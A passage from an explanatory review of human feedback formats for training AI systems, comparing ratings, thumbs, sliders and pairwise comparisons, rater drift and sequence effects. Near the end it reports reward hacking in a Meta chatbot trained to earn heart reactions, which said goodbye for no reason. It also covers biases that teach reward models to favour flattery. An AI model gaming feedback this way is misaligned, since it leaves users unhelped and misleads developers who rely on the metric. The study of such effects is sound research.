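Ji and Chen ran the images from each short stretch of play through a pretrained network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. They plotted these lists with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map, and coloured each point by its rating. For most people, neighbouring points had different colours, a sign that they had rated similar behaviour differently, although this was less obvious in Bowling. They also picked out pairs of moments that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the two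 ratings were often very different.

Ji and Chen's colour-coded ratings are decent evidence that people rated similar-looking moments differently, but weak evidence that their expectations rose. The colours show the ratings but not when people gave them, so random errors, slow reactions or tiredness could produce the same scatter. If expectations rose, the later of two matched moments should tend to get the lower rating. Ji and Chen could have counted how often this happened, but they report no count.

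Similar images can also show behaviour that deserves different ratings. The agents see only part of their surroundings, so an agent is exploring when it first enters an area but may be wasting time when it returns. A person can therefore praise the first visit and criticise the second without changing their standard.

#### From ratings to comparisons

GUIDE trained a regression model to predict the raw ratings, then used it to continue training the agent after the person left. Pref-GUIDE replaces the regression with comparisons between ratings that are close together in time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and assumes the person's standard stays the same for that long. It compares every pair of these ratings, which gives 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the range (0.1 points), the comparison counts as a tie.

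Suppose a person rates two moments 0.6 and 0.2 early in training. Later, the person has become stricter by 0.5 points and rates two similar moments 0.1 and −0.3. A regression model trained on these ratings gets conflicting targets for similar moments, but the comparison within each pair still favours the first moment. Pref-GUIDE trains a reward model on these comparisons with the same formula that language-model developers use for pairwise preferences.

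Comparing ratings only within short windows discards the differences between windows. If the agent does badly for a minute and gets −0.8 throughout, then does well for a minute and gets +0.8 throughout, nearly all the comparisons are ties. The reward model can learn that the second minute was better only from the few windows that include the change, or from similar behaviour at other times.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines feedback from all 50 evaluators. It first trains a separate reward model for each person. Each model then votes on every pair of moments, including pairs from other people's sessions, and the average vote becomes the new label. If 35 models rate moment A higher, 10 rate B higher and 5 rate them about equally, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75 in favour of A. A final reward model learns from these averaged labels.

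#### Results by task

Ji and Chen let the agents train on the learned rewards for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. They reported results for all 50 people and for the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests, whose feedback had trained better agents in the earlier work.

With the top 15, the individual version of Pref-GUIDE did significantly better than regression on raw ratings in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than regression in Find Treasure. The voting version did best in every game with both groups. It also beat a detailed reward written by experts in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, but Bowling had no such reward for comparison.

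Removing either the five-second window or the rule for ties made the individual version worse. The effect of removing the window is better evidence of drift than the t-SNE maps, because it suggests that ratings from nearby moments are more comparable than ratings from distant ones. But the same would be true if people got tired or the baseline of their ratings wandered, so this result doesn't show that rising expectations caused the drift.

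The benefit of pooling depended on the method. A single reward model trained on everyone's combined data worked well in Bowling but did worse than voting in the two harder games. Replacing the averaged votes with the majority result also reduced performance, because a 26 to 24 split then counts as much as a unanimous vote.

The window method suits graded ratings better than thumbs because thumbs produce more ties. If a person gives a thumbs up to k of ten moments, only k × (10 − k) of the 45 comparisons aren't ties. That is at most 25, and it falls to 9 if the person approves of nine moments and to zero if they approve of all ten.

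### When everything else gets better

Rising expectations are easier to see when people judge something that can't change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of language models whose versions were fixed. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad".

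For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent over about five months. If perceived quality follows a bell curve, that increase is equivalent to raising the threshold for an acceptable answer by about 0.29 standard deviations.

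People's preferences between the two models barely changed in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Some voters no longer found the answers good enough, though they would probably still have ranked them the same way.

Chen and colleagues separated changes in people's standards from changes in who was voting. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 percentage points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere.

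Voters' standards seem to have changed slowly, with experience over weeks or months rather than with the last answer they read. The website chooses which models people see, so some voters had just seen a strong model by chance, and they were no harsher on the next pair.

The main rival explanation is that people asked harder questions over time. The trend stayed between 1.57 and 1.63 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, and it was 1.30 for easy prompts in English. But the data don't include the prompts, so the questions may have become harder in ways the difficulty labels missed. "The same voter" means the same network address, which several people can share. The average model also improved almost linearly over time, so the data can't prove that better models caused the change.

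Across the website, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 per cent in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that an average model from the end would be expected to score 78 per cent against an average model from the start. The rejection rate alone did not reflect this improvement.

Psychologists call a change in a person's internal standard *recalibration*, which is one kind of *response shift*. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes a training method designed to allow for recalibration. Early in training, when nearly everything the agent does is poor, the method uses several rating levels to distinguish degrees of poor behaviour. It later merges them into one and adds new levels at the top. In principle, this follows the rater's changing standards, but the paper relies on earlier research for the psychology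 and doesn't measure recalibration in its own raters.

### What an unchanged control can and can't show

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a control to check whether an AI system's research ideas were really getting better. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from the AI system. The seventh, the control, was the same human-written idea in both rounds, and the participants were not told it would repeat.

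Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned how the system selected ideas to match the first set of ratings. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the score of the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points. With each person's change on the control subtracted, the new AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones, a difference that is not statistically significant.

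Zhang and colleagues conclude that the researchers' standards had drifted and that the AI system's gain was only apparent. The evidence for an average drift is weak, because the control's gain was not significant either (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Each person's rating of the control had a typical error of about 1.6 points, so even the average change across 63 people is uncertain by about 0.28 points, which is as large as the AI system's gain that the control was meant to check.

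The ratings of the AI ideas are another reason to doubt that the researchers had become more generous towards everything. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas in the second round had also appeared in the first. Ratings rose by 0.29 points between rounds for all the AI ideas together, but by 0.57 for those that appeared in only one round. If the overlap was similar for everyone, ratings of the repeated ideas must have stayed roughly level, whereas more generous researchers would probably have rated them higher too.

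The study gives better evidence that a single rating is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating of an idea must move by about 4.4 points before we can safely conclude that their opinion has changed. They also tested several possible causes of the shift, including the quality of the preceding ideas, the time of day and the number of days between rounds, and none was significant. People gave much the same weight to originality, clarity and other qualities in both rounds.

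### When a different person starts rating

Adding a new rater can shift ratings in the same way as a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that interviews job candidates by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist that covered delays, interruptions, sound quality and other aspects of the interview. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

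The second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. The effect on the average is

change in average score = change in the agent + change in (second reviewer's share × severity)

In the batch of 10 August, the second reviewer scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43 per cent), which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. The agent had improved by 0.48 standard deviations since early May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. The raw scores showed no trend over the whole period, and the improvement appeared only after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers.

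This adjustment was possible because both reviewers had worked on the same batches. If the first had left when the second arrived, nobody could have told whether lower ratings came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. But overlap doesn't reveal drift that the reviewers share. If both had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve.

The gap between reviewers depended heavily on the question. It was 1.40 standard deviations for delays, where reviewers had to decide how long a pause was too long, and close to zero for whether the video froze. The second reviewer was more lenient on the most serious failures, flagging them less often. Correcting for strictness by subtracting the same number from all of that reviewer's scores would therefore have been wrong for most questions.

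Differences in strictness still affected the scores, even though each item on the checklist was pass or fail. Asking whether an event had happened seems to have helped. A thumb is usually closer to the question about delays, because the person has to decide how good is good enough.

With scales, people also differ in how widely they spread their answers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgements of aesthetics on a five-point scale, and the raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave the highest or lowest score 10 per cent of the time, and another 81 per cent. Raters agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, but one person's comparisons can also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time.

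### The previous item and fatigue

Ratings can also change from one minute to the next because of what came just before. A judgement can move towards the previous one, which is called *assimilation*, or away from it, which is called *contrast*. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* found both at once in ratings of faces and ringtones. A face got a higher rating if the person had just given a high rating, but a lower one if the previous face was more attractive. Each extra point on the previous rating added 0.21 points to the next.

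If that figure held for the robot arm, the same move would be rated about 0.8 points higher after a move rated 9 than after one rated 5. Moves that usually follow good moves would then be rated too highly. More ratings wouldn't fix this error, because it doesn't average out when moves keep occurring in the same order.

*Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* found assimilation even when people responded by moving a bar with no numbers on it, so the effect isn't just a habit of pressing the same key again. Whether a rating moves towards or away from the previous one can depend on how people relate the two items. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes gymnastics judges whose scores moved towards the previous score when they thought the two gymnasts came from the same country, and away from it when they thought the countries differed. *Sequential effects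 in preference decision* also found assimilation, and suggests it occurred because the task didn't require people to compare one item with the next.

Earlier decisions also affect later ones when there are only two options. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites evidence from courts and loan reviews that a decision tends to be the opposite of the one before. It also cites a hiring study in which assessors marked candidates more harshly after being generous to earlier ones. If people gave thumbs ratings in the same way, a run of good moves would eventually get an undeserved thumbs down.

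*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a way to measure these effects by repeating the items in the same order for some blocks and in a new order for others. If sequence matters, repeated ratings should differ more when the order changes. The robot-arm experiment probably did not capture this source of error, since most of its clips came after the same clip both times. Its self-agreement figures may therefore be higher than they would be for clips shown in a random order.

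The evidence that fatigue changes ratings is weaker than the popularity of that explanation suggests. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people used a slider to rate pairs of chatbot answers, either as text or as speech. At the average pace, 20 pairs took about 26 minutes for text and 45 minutes for speech. People got faster over time, but their average ratings didn't change. Tired people could still make larger errors in both directions without changing the average. Order did have an effect within pairs, where people rated the second answer slightly higher than the first.

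### Which format is hit harder?

Scales are more affected by differences in how people use the range, and by small changes in standards when the agent's behaviour is varied. Thumbs are more affected when most of the behaviour is close to the person's threshold. In the experiment with the virtual dog, changing the earlier walks from bad to alright lowered the average rating by 28 points on a 100-point slider. But the median went from clearly positive to clearly negative, so a typical person using thumbs would probably have switched from thumbs up to thumbs down, which is the full range. The Chatbot Arena votes are the best evidence that this matters outside the laboratory, because "both are bad" is a yes-or-no judgement about whether either response was good enough, and those judgements drifted for more than a year.

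How thumbs and scales compare on sequence effects is mostly guesswork. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* notes that a two-way task modelled on a dating app limited the impact of the previous face, but the court and loan decisions suggest that two-way answers can have their own bias. None of the studies of fatigue or improving learners compared thumbs with a scale, and the arm in the robot experiment never improved. A better test would randomly assign people to use thumbs or a scale while they train an agent that is improving, and show them the same few recordings at intervals over several days.

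## Experiments with more levels, sliders and comparisons

Yu and colleagues compared two levels with eleven, which leaves out the scales in between and formats in which people compare two behaviours. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, a person watches a clip of one or two seconds and puts it in one of n classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good".

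### Turning classes into a loss

Because rating classes may be unevenly spaced, White and colleagues let the ratings themselves determine where one class ends and the next begins. The algorithm trains a reward model in four steps:

1. The model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up.
2. The algorithm rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result R.
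3. It sorts the clips by R and places the boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the person put in it. If the person called three of ten clips bad, five ok and two good, the first boundary falls between the third- and fourth-lowest clips.
4. It calculates the probability that the person would put each clip in each class, and adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's actual choices more probable.

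The formula for the fourth step is

P(class i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

Here Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and a larger k means more trust in the ratings. The loss for each clip is −log P for the class the person chose. Suppose the boundaries are 0.3 and 0.8, k is 30, and a clip has an R of 0.6. The model gives "ok" a probability of 98 per cent and "good" 1.5 per cent. The loss is 0.02 if the person said "ok" and 4.2 if the person said "good", in which case training pushes the clip's predicted reward up.

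With two classes and a boundary at B, the formula reduces to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(R − B))

This is the same curve that language-model developers use for pairwise preferences, with the boundary in place of the second answer.

Because the boundaries come from the counts, the method can handle generous raters and unevenly spaced levels, but not drift, since it pools early and late ratings. It also gets no direct information about which of two clips rated "good" is better.

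### How many levels help

White and colleagues first used simulated raters that never made mistakes. On a simulated walking robot, with 1,000 labels, more rating classes gave better performance, and five or six classes beat pairwise preferences. On a four-legged robot, with 2,000 labels, two or three classes beat preferences, but adding more made the results worse. Human confusion can't explain that drop, and White and colleagues suspect it was caused by the evenly spaced boundaries they used to generate the ratings.

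White and colleagues then tested two to eight classes with a real person teaching a simulated running robot called Cheetah. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. They suggest that it is hard to attach a meaning to each of eight classes.

This is weak evidence about people, because the only rater was one of the researchers and there were three runs for each number of classes. The formula could also be partly responsible. If the classes are evenly spaced and k is fixed, going from two classes to eight makes the modelled boundaries four times as blurred. And Preston and Colman found that ratings were reliable with eight to eleven levels.

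The best number of rating levels probably depends on the task. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate a simulated robot arm. Two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, three worked best for opening a drawer, and four did worse on both. Luu and colleagues point out that a puck is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open. The rater was a model and there were three runs per setting, so the exact numbers may not apply to people, but the explanation could.

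Luu and colleagues also ran into a problem that affects any rating format. Early in training nearly every clip is "bad", so a batch of training data may contain only one class, which gives the algorithm no basis for placing the boundaries between classes. They ensured every batch included all the classes, and they gave rare classes more weight. Comparisons are less prone to this problem because each one that isn't a tie has a winner and a loser.

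### Good-or-bad ratings against pairs

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores. White and colleagues tested this with 20 non-experts. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order. Seven people taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a simulated swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip.

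People gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison involves two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing (about 17 against 14). On the questionnaire, people found comparisons more demanding, difficult and frustrating, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. They liked the two formats equally overall, though one person preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge.

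The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. With seven people per task, one bad session matters a lot. One Cheetah agent trained on ratings finished with a reward below −10, while most of the others finished above 20. White and colleagues also plot results for the three best participants in each task. There, the agents trained on ratings consistently did better, but the participants were picked afterwards, which makes that result hard to trust. The backflip had no programmed reward, and the researchers judged the videos themselves.

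There is decent evidence that good-or-bad ratings take less work than comparisons between short, similar-looking clips. The study's 20 participants had only two classes to choose from, so it doesn't show how much effort longer scales take.

Luu and colleagues also compared ratings with preferences, asking Gemini the same number of questions for each. Ratings did about equally well on the drawer task and much better on the other six tasks or groups of tasks. But their rating method included their own improvements for handling unbalanced and noisy labels, while the preference method was an existing one, so the rating format may not explain the whole difference.

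People can also compare behaviours in groups instead of pairs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface for doing this. In ten sessions with expert users, it produced an average final reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for a pairwise interface after the same 21 minutes of feedback. It did better in seven of the ten sessions, which could easily happen by chance if the two interfaces were equally good.

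### A slider for how much better

A slider can show how much better one robot path is than another. Ignoring errors and rounding, Wilde and colleagues model its position as

position = [r(P) − r(Q)] / (α × δ), limited to between −1 and 1

Here r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards the person assigns to the two paths, each a weighted sum of features such as speed and height. The largest difference in reward between any two paths is δ, and the person pushes the slider all the way when the difference reaches a fraction α of δ. Suppose δ is 10 and path P is better by 2. Someone with an α of 1 moves the slider to 0.2, and someone with an α of 0.25 moves it to 0.8. The algorithm estimates α along with the weights, so it can allow for how far different people tend to move the slider.

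Wilde and colleagues first simulated 284 users of a self-driving car for each method. The simulated users compared two paths, either with a slider or by choosing one path, the other, or "about equal". After 20 questions picked to be informative, the match between the learned and true weights (1 is perfect) was almost 0.9 with the slider and just under 0.8 with choices. The car's behaviour differed much less. It earned 100 per cent of the best possible reward with the slider and 97 or 98 per cent with choices.

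The simulated users were also more consistent than real ones. Their errors on the slider had a standard deviation of 0.1, while a value of 0.35 best fitted three real people in a pilot. In another simulation with errors of 0.3, the slider still helped, although it hardly improved predictions of the users' answers.

Then 18 people in one study and 14 in another taught a robot arm how they wanted it to serve a drink. They answered ten questions with each method and afterwards rated the robot's final path. The log-likelihoods in the table measure how well the learned model predicted ten further slider answers, and higher (less negative) values are better. The other scores are out of 5.

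| | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new answers, random questions | −51.2 | −36.2 |
| Predicting new answers, informative questions | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Satisfaction with the path, random questions | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Satisfaction with the path, informative questions | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of use, first study | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Ease of use, second study | 4.6 | 3.6 |

In both studies, the slider's advantage in prediction is highly statistically significant, but the differences in satisfaction aren't significant. People found the slider harder to use and, surprisingly, no more expressive.

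A model trained on slider answers might be better at predicting slider answers simply because it was trained on them, so Wilde and colleagues had the models from the first study predict a mixture of slider answers and choices. The models trained on slider answers still did better, but the predictions weren't very good in absolute terms. The slider had 21 positions, so if the scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, giving every position equal probability would score about −30. Only the slider with informative questions did slightly better than that.

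### The same experts rating and comparing

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes a study in which 15 experts both rated and compared Chinese paintings. There were 150 paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings in each. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of paintings in their category on the same qualities.

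| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Correct ordering of paintings from high, medium and low quality groups | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Agreement of each expert's ranking with the whole panel's | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Comparisons did better on all four measures, but they also used far more data. For each quality, each expert compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once. A fairer test converts each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. In that test, agreement corrected for chance was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Practice could explain some of this smaller advantage, because the experts had already studied every painting before comparing them.

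The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, and the ratings took about seven. In 108 hours, the experts could have rated every painting about 15 times. The study doesn't show which format gives the better ranking for the same amount of work.

Comparisons alone couldn't place paintings on the 1 to 5 scale, so the researchers also used ratings. For each category and quality, they picked three to six anchor paintings that the experts had rated 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement. They then calculated scores from the comparisons, much as chess organisations calculate players' ratings from games. The calculation pulled the anchor paintings towards their agreed ratings, and an S-shaped formula then converted the results to the 1 to 5 scale.

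With the anchors, scores calculated in two ways differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. The anchors stabilise the scale, but this agreement doesn't show that a painting with a score of 4 deserves it, since both calculations used the same anchors.

### When a comparison magnifies the wrong difference

Experts can agree with each other while responding to something irrelevant. Comparisons may encourage this, because placing two answers side by side draws attention to any difference between them, including style.

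Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested comparisons against separate scores, using language models as the raters. They took pairs of chatbot answers, found which one each model preferred, and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won in about 35 per cent of cases when the models compared the two answers, but in only 9 per cent when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

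In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions perfectly, so neither should have won. The models gave both answers the same score 85 to 93 per cent of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time when comparing them directly, even though the prompt offered that option. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded assertive, the models' comparisons became much less accurate, while their separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

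All four raters were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are well behind current models. People are also misled by assertive writing, but this experiment can't show whether it misleads them more when they compare than when they score. The results are a reason to check whether the more consistent format is also the more accurate one.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

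Ratings and pairwise comparisons can favour different answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked 13 people on Mechanical Turk to rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 to compare the same answers in pairs. For each of 500 pairs, they combined three people's ratings and three people's comparisons. The ratings implied the same result as the comparisons only 40.6 per cent of the time.

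Most of the mismatches between the two formats involve ties. In 45 per cent of pairs, the answers tied under one format and one of them won under the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs that had a winner under both.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the combined view of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 per cent, which is almost the same. The format could still have some effect, because the ratings and the comparisons each combined three people's judgements, which should have produced better agreement than comparing one person with a group. People's explanations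 also suggest that they weighed an answer's qualities differently in the two formats. Having the same people use both formats would separate these causes.

### Four different outcomes

These studies seem to disagree about which format is best partly because they measured different outcomes. *Consistency* is whether a judgement stays the same when the same person repeats it or someone else makes it. *Accuracy* is whether the judgement matches what the designer wants to know.

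*Effort* matters because it limits how much feedback people will give. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, half an hour yields about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons, so a comparison has to be about 1.6 times as useful as a rating to make up for the extra time it takes. *Final performance* depends on all of these and on the algorithm, and it can hide real differences in the feedback. In the drink-serving task, ten questions were probably enough to find a path people liked, so a better model of how they felt about the bad paths didn't change the result.

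| Study | Consistency | Accuracy | Effort | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | – | – | Speed and questionnaire | Programmed reward, videos |
| Wilde and colleagues | – | Prediction of new answers | Ease of use | Satisfaction with the path |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Agreement among experts | Order of rough quality groups | Hours worked | – |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Flips after a change of style | Formatting checks | – | – |
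| Bansal and colleagues | Match between formats | – | – | Wins against another chatbot |

Designers usually care most about final performance, but somebody has to judge how well a chatbot performs, and the format of that judgement can affect which system wins. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

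When people compared the answers directly, the comparison-trained system won 45.1 per cent of the time, the rating-trained system 39.2 per cent, and the original chatbot 33.9 per cent. When people rated each answer separately, the two trained systems beat the original by 4.3 and 5 points, and the comparison-trained system no longer led. Researchers can use a simulated robot's programmed reward to determine which system is better, but chatbots usually have no such reward.

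## Thumbs and heart reactions in deployed chatbots

Most chatbots have a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart button next to each reply. The reactions cost the company nothing and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. But users choose whether and when to react, and to which replies, whereas Yu and colleagues' raters had to judge every clip.

A heart therefore depends on two things:

P(heart) = P(person likes the reply) × P(person reacts, given that they like it)

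Suppose 90 per cent of people like a clear explanation, but only one in 1,000 of them reacts with a heart. Only 60 per cent like a warm goodbye, but five in 1,000 of them react. The explanation then gets hearts 0.09 per cent of the time and the goodbye 0.3 per cent, so training a system to earn hearts will favour goodbyes. Collecting more hearts would make these rates more precise but would not correct the bias.

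The same thing can happen with two buttons. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies satisfy users and the other 100 don't. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users press thumbs up and 5 per cent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs down, the chatbot gets nine thumbs up and five thumbs down, an approval rate of 64 per cent. If the dissatisfied users get tired of complaining and only 1 per cent of them react, approval rises to 90 per cent even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

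In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share of these rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the conversations or the raters had changed. For example, as models improve, fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

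Voluntary reactions can be more informative than requested ones. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, they were the better guide to how safe people said they had felt.

### Meta's heart button

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn hearts. Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a reply, and about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts best predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to come back.

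They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether each would get a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they *upsampled* replies that had one, including far more than their natural share, so that these made up 10 per cent of the examples. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, liked it or never noticed the button.

Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of heart reactions. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

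They then trained three versions of the chatbot, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each and varying the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in an *A/B test*, which assigns users to versions at random.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
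| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is clearly real, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 per cent. The smaller gain is less certain, because its interval runs from 0.7 to 19 per cent and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

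Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages don't mean much, because only differences between scores matter in this kind of reward model. If the scores follow the usual formula for pairwise preferences, a gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that people would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56 per cent of the time.

#### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

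People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot trained with the largest reward for hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it repeatedly said goodbye and wished the user well. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. This is reward hacking, since a premature goodbye can get more hearts without helping the user.

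The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28 per cent gain. If replies with "bye" still received hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share of replies from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add only about 2 per cent to total hearts. Most of the gain more likely came from replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

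Ending conversations early could also raise the heart rate without users giving any more hearts. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart. If each conversation has ten replies, 0.1 per cent of replies get a heart. If the chatbot cuts conversations to eight replies, the rate rises to 0.125 per cent, a 25 per cent increase. Han and colleagues measured hearts per prompt, so hearts per conversation would be a useful check.

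The reward model also tended to give lower scores to refusals, including correct ones, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering out such examples hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### What a predicted probability means after upsampling

Upsampling changes what the reward model's predictions mean. The training data had nine replies without a heart for each one with a heart, whereas real traffic has 999. To get from the training odds to the real odds, divide by 999/9, which is 111. For a predicted probability p, the real probability is

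p / (p + 111 × (1 − p))

| Prediction on the training mix | Probability in real use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

If the hearts and non-hearts in the training data were random samples of each kind, fewer than one in 100 users, rather than half, would give a heart to a reply with a score of 50 per cent.

The correction never changes which reply scores highest, so it makes no difference when an algorithm only picks the best of several candidates, but it matters when someone averages the scores or adds them to other rewards. Without the correction, a rise from 10 to 50 per cent looks as large as a rise from 50 to 90, but the first brings about 8 extra hearts per 1,000 replies and the second about 66.

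### Why Meta used thumbs only to rank candidates

Another Meta team decided against optimising directly for thumbs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs up, thumbs down, hearts and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up model largely agreed with a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, but the team found four biases that made such models too easy to exploit.

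One problem is that thumbs come late. If a chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, users leave the question unrated and give the answer a thumbs up. A model trained on these ratings learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible. TAMER and COACH also have to match a delayed rating to the right action, but there the delay is a fraction of a second.

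Thumbs also cluster at the end of chats, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments, so the model learns to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to the problem OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The other two biases come from the context of the reply. Approval rates differ between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict thumbs well from the use alone, regardless of the reply's quality. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier messages. If 90 per cent of thumbs in role-play are positive and 50 per cent in image generation, a model that uses only these rates will look accurate but be useless for choosing between two replies to the same request. These biases would do little harm if they added the same amount to every candidate reply's score, but they become dangerous when a reply can steer the conversation towards a use or mood that gets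 more approval.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of the four biases, so it isn't clear which was most harmful. The explanations are plausible, and the second closely matches what happened with hearts.

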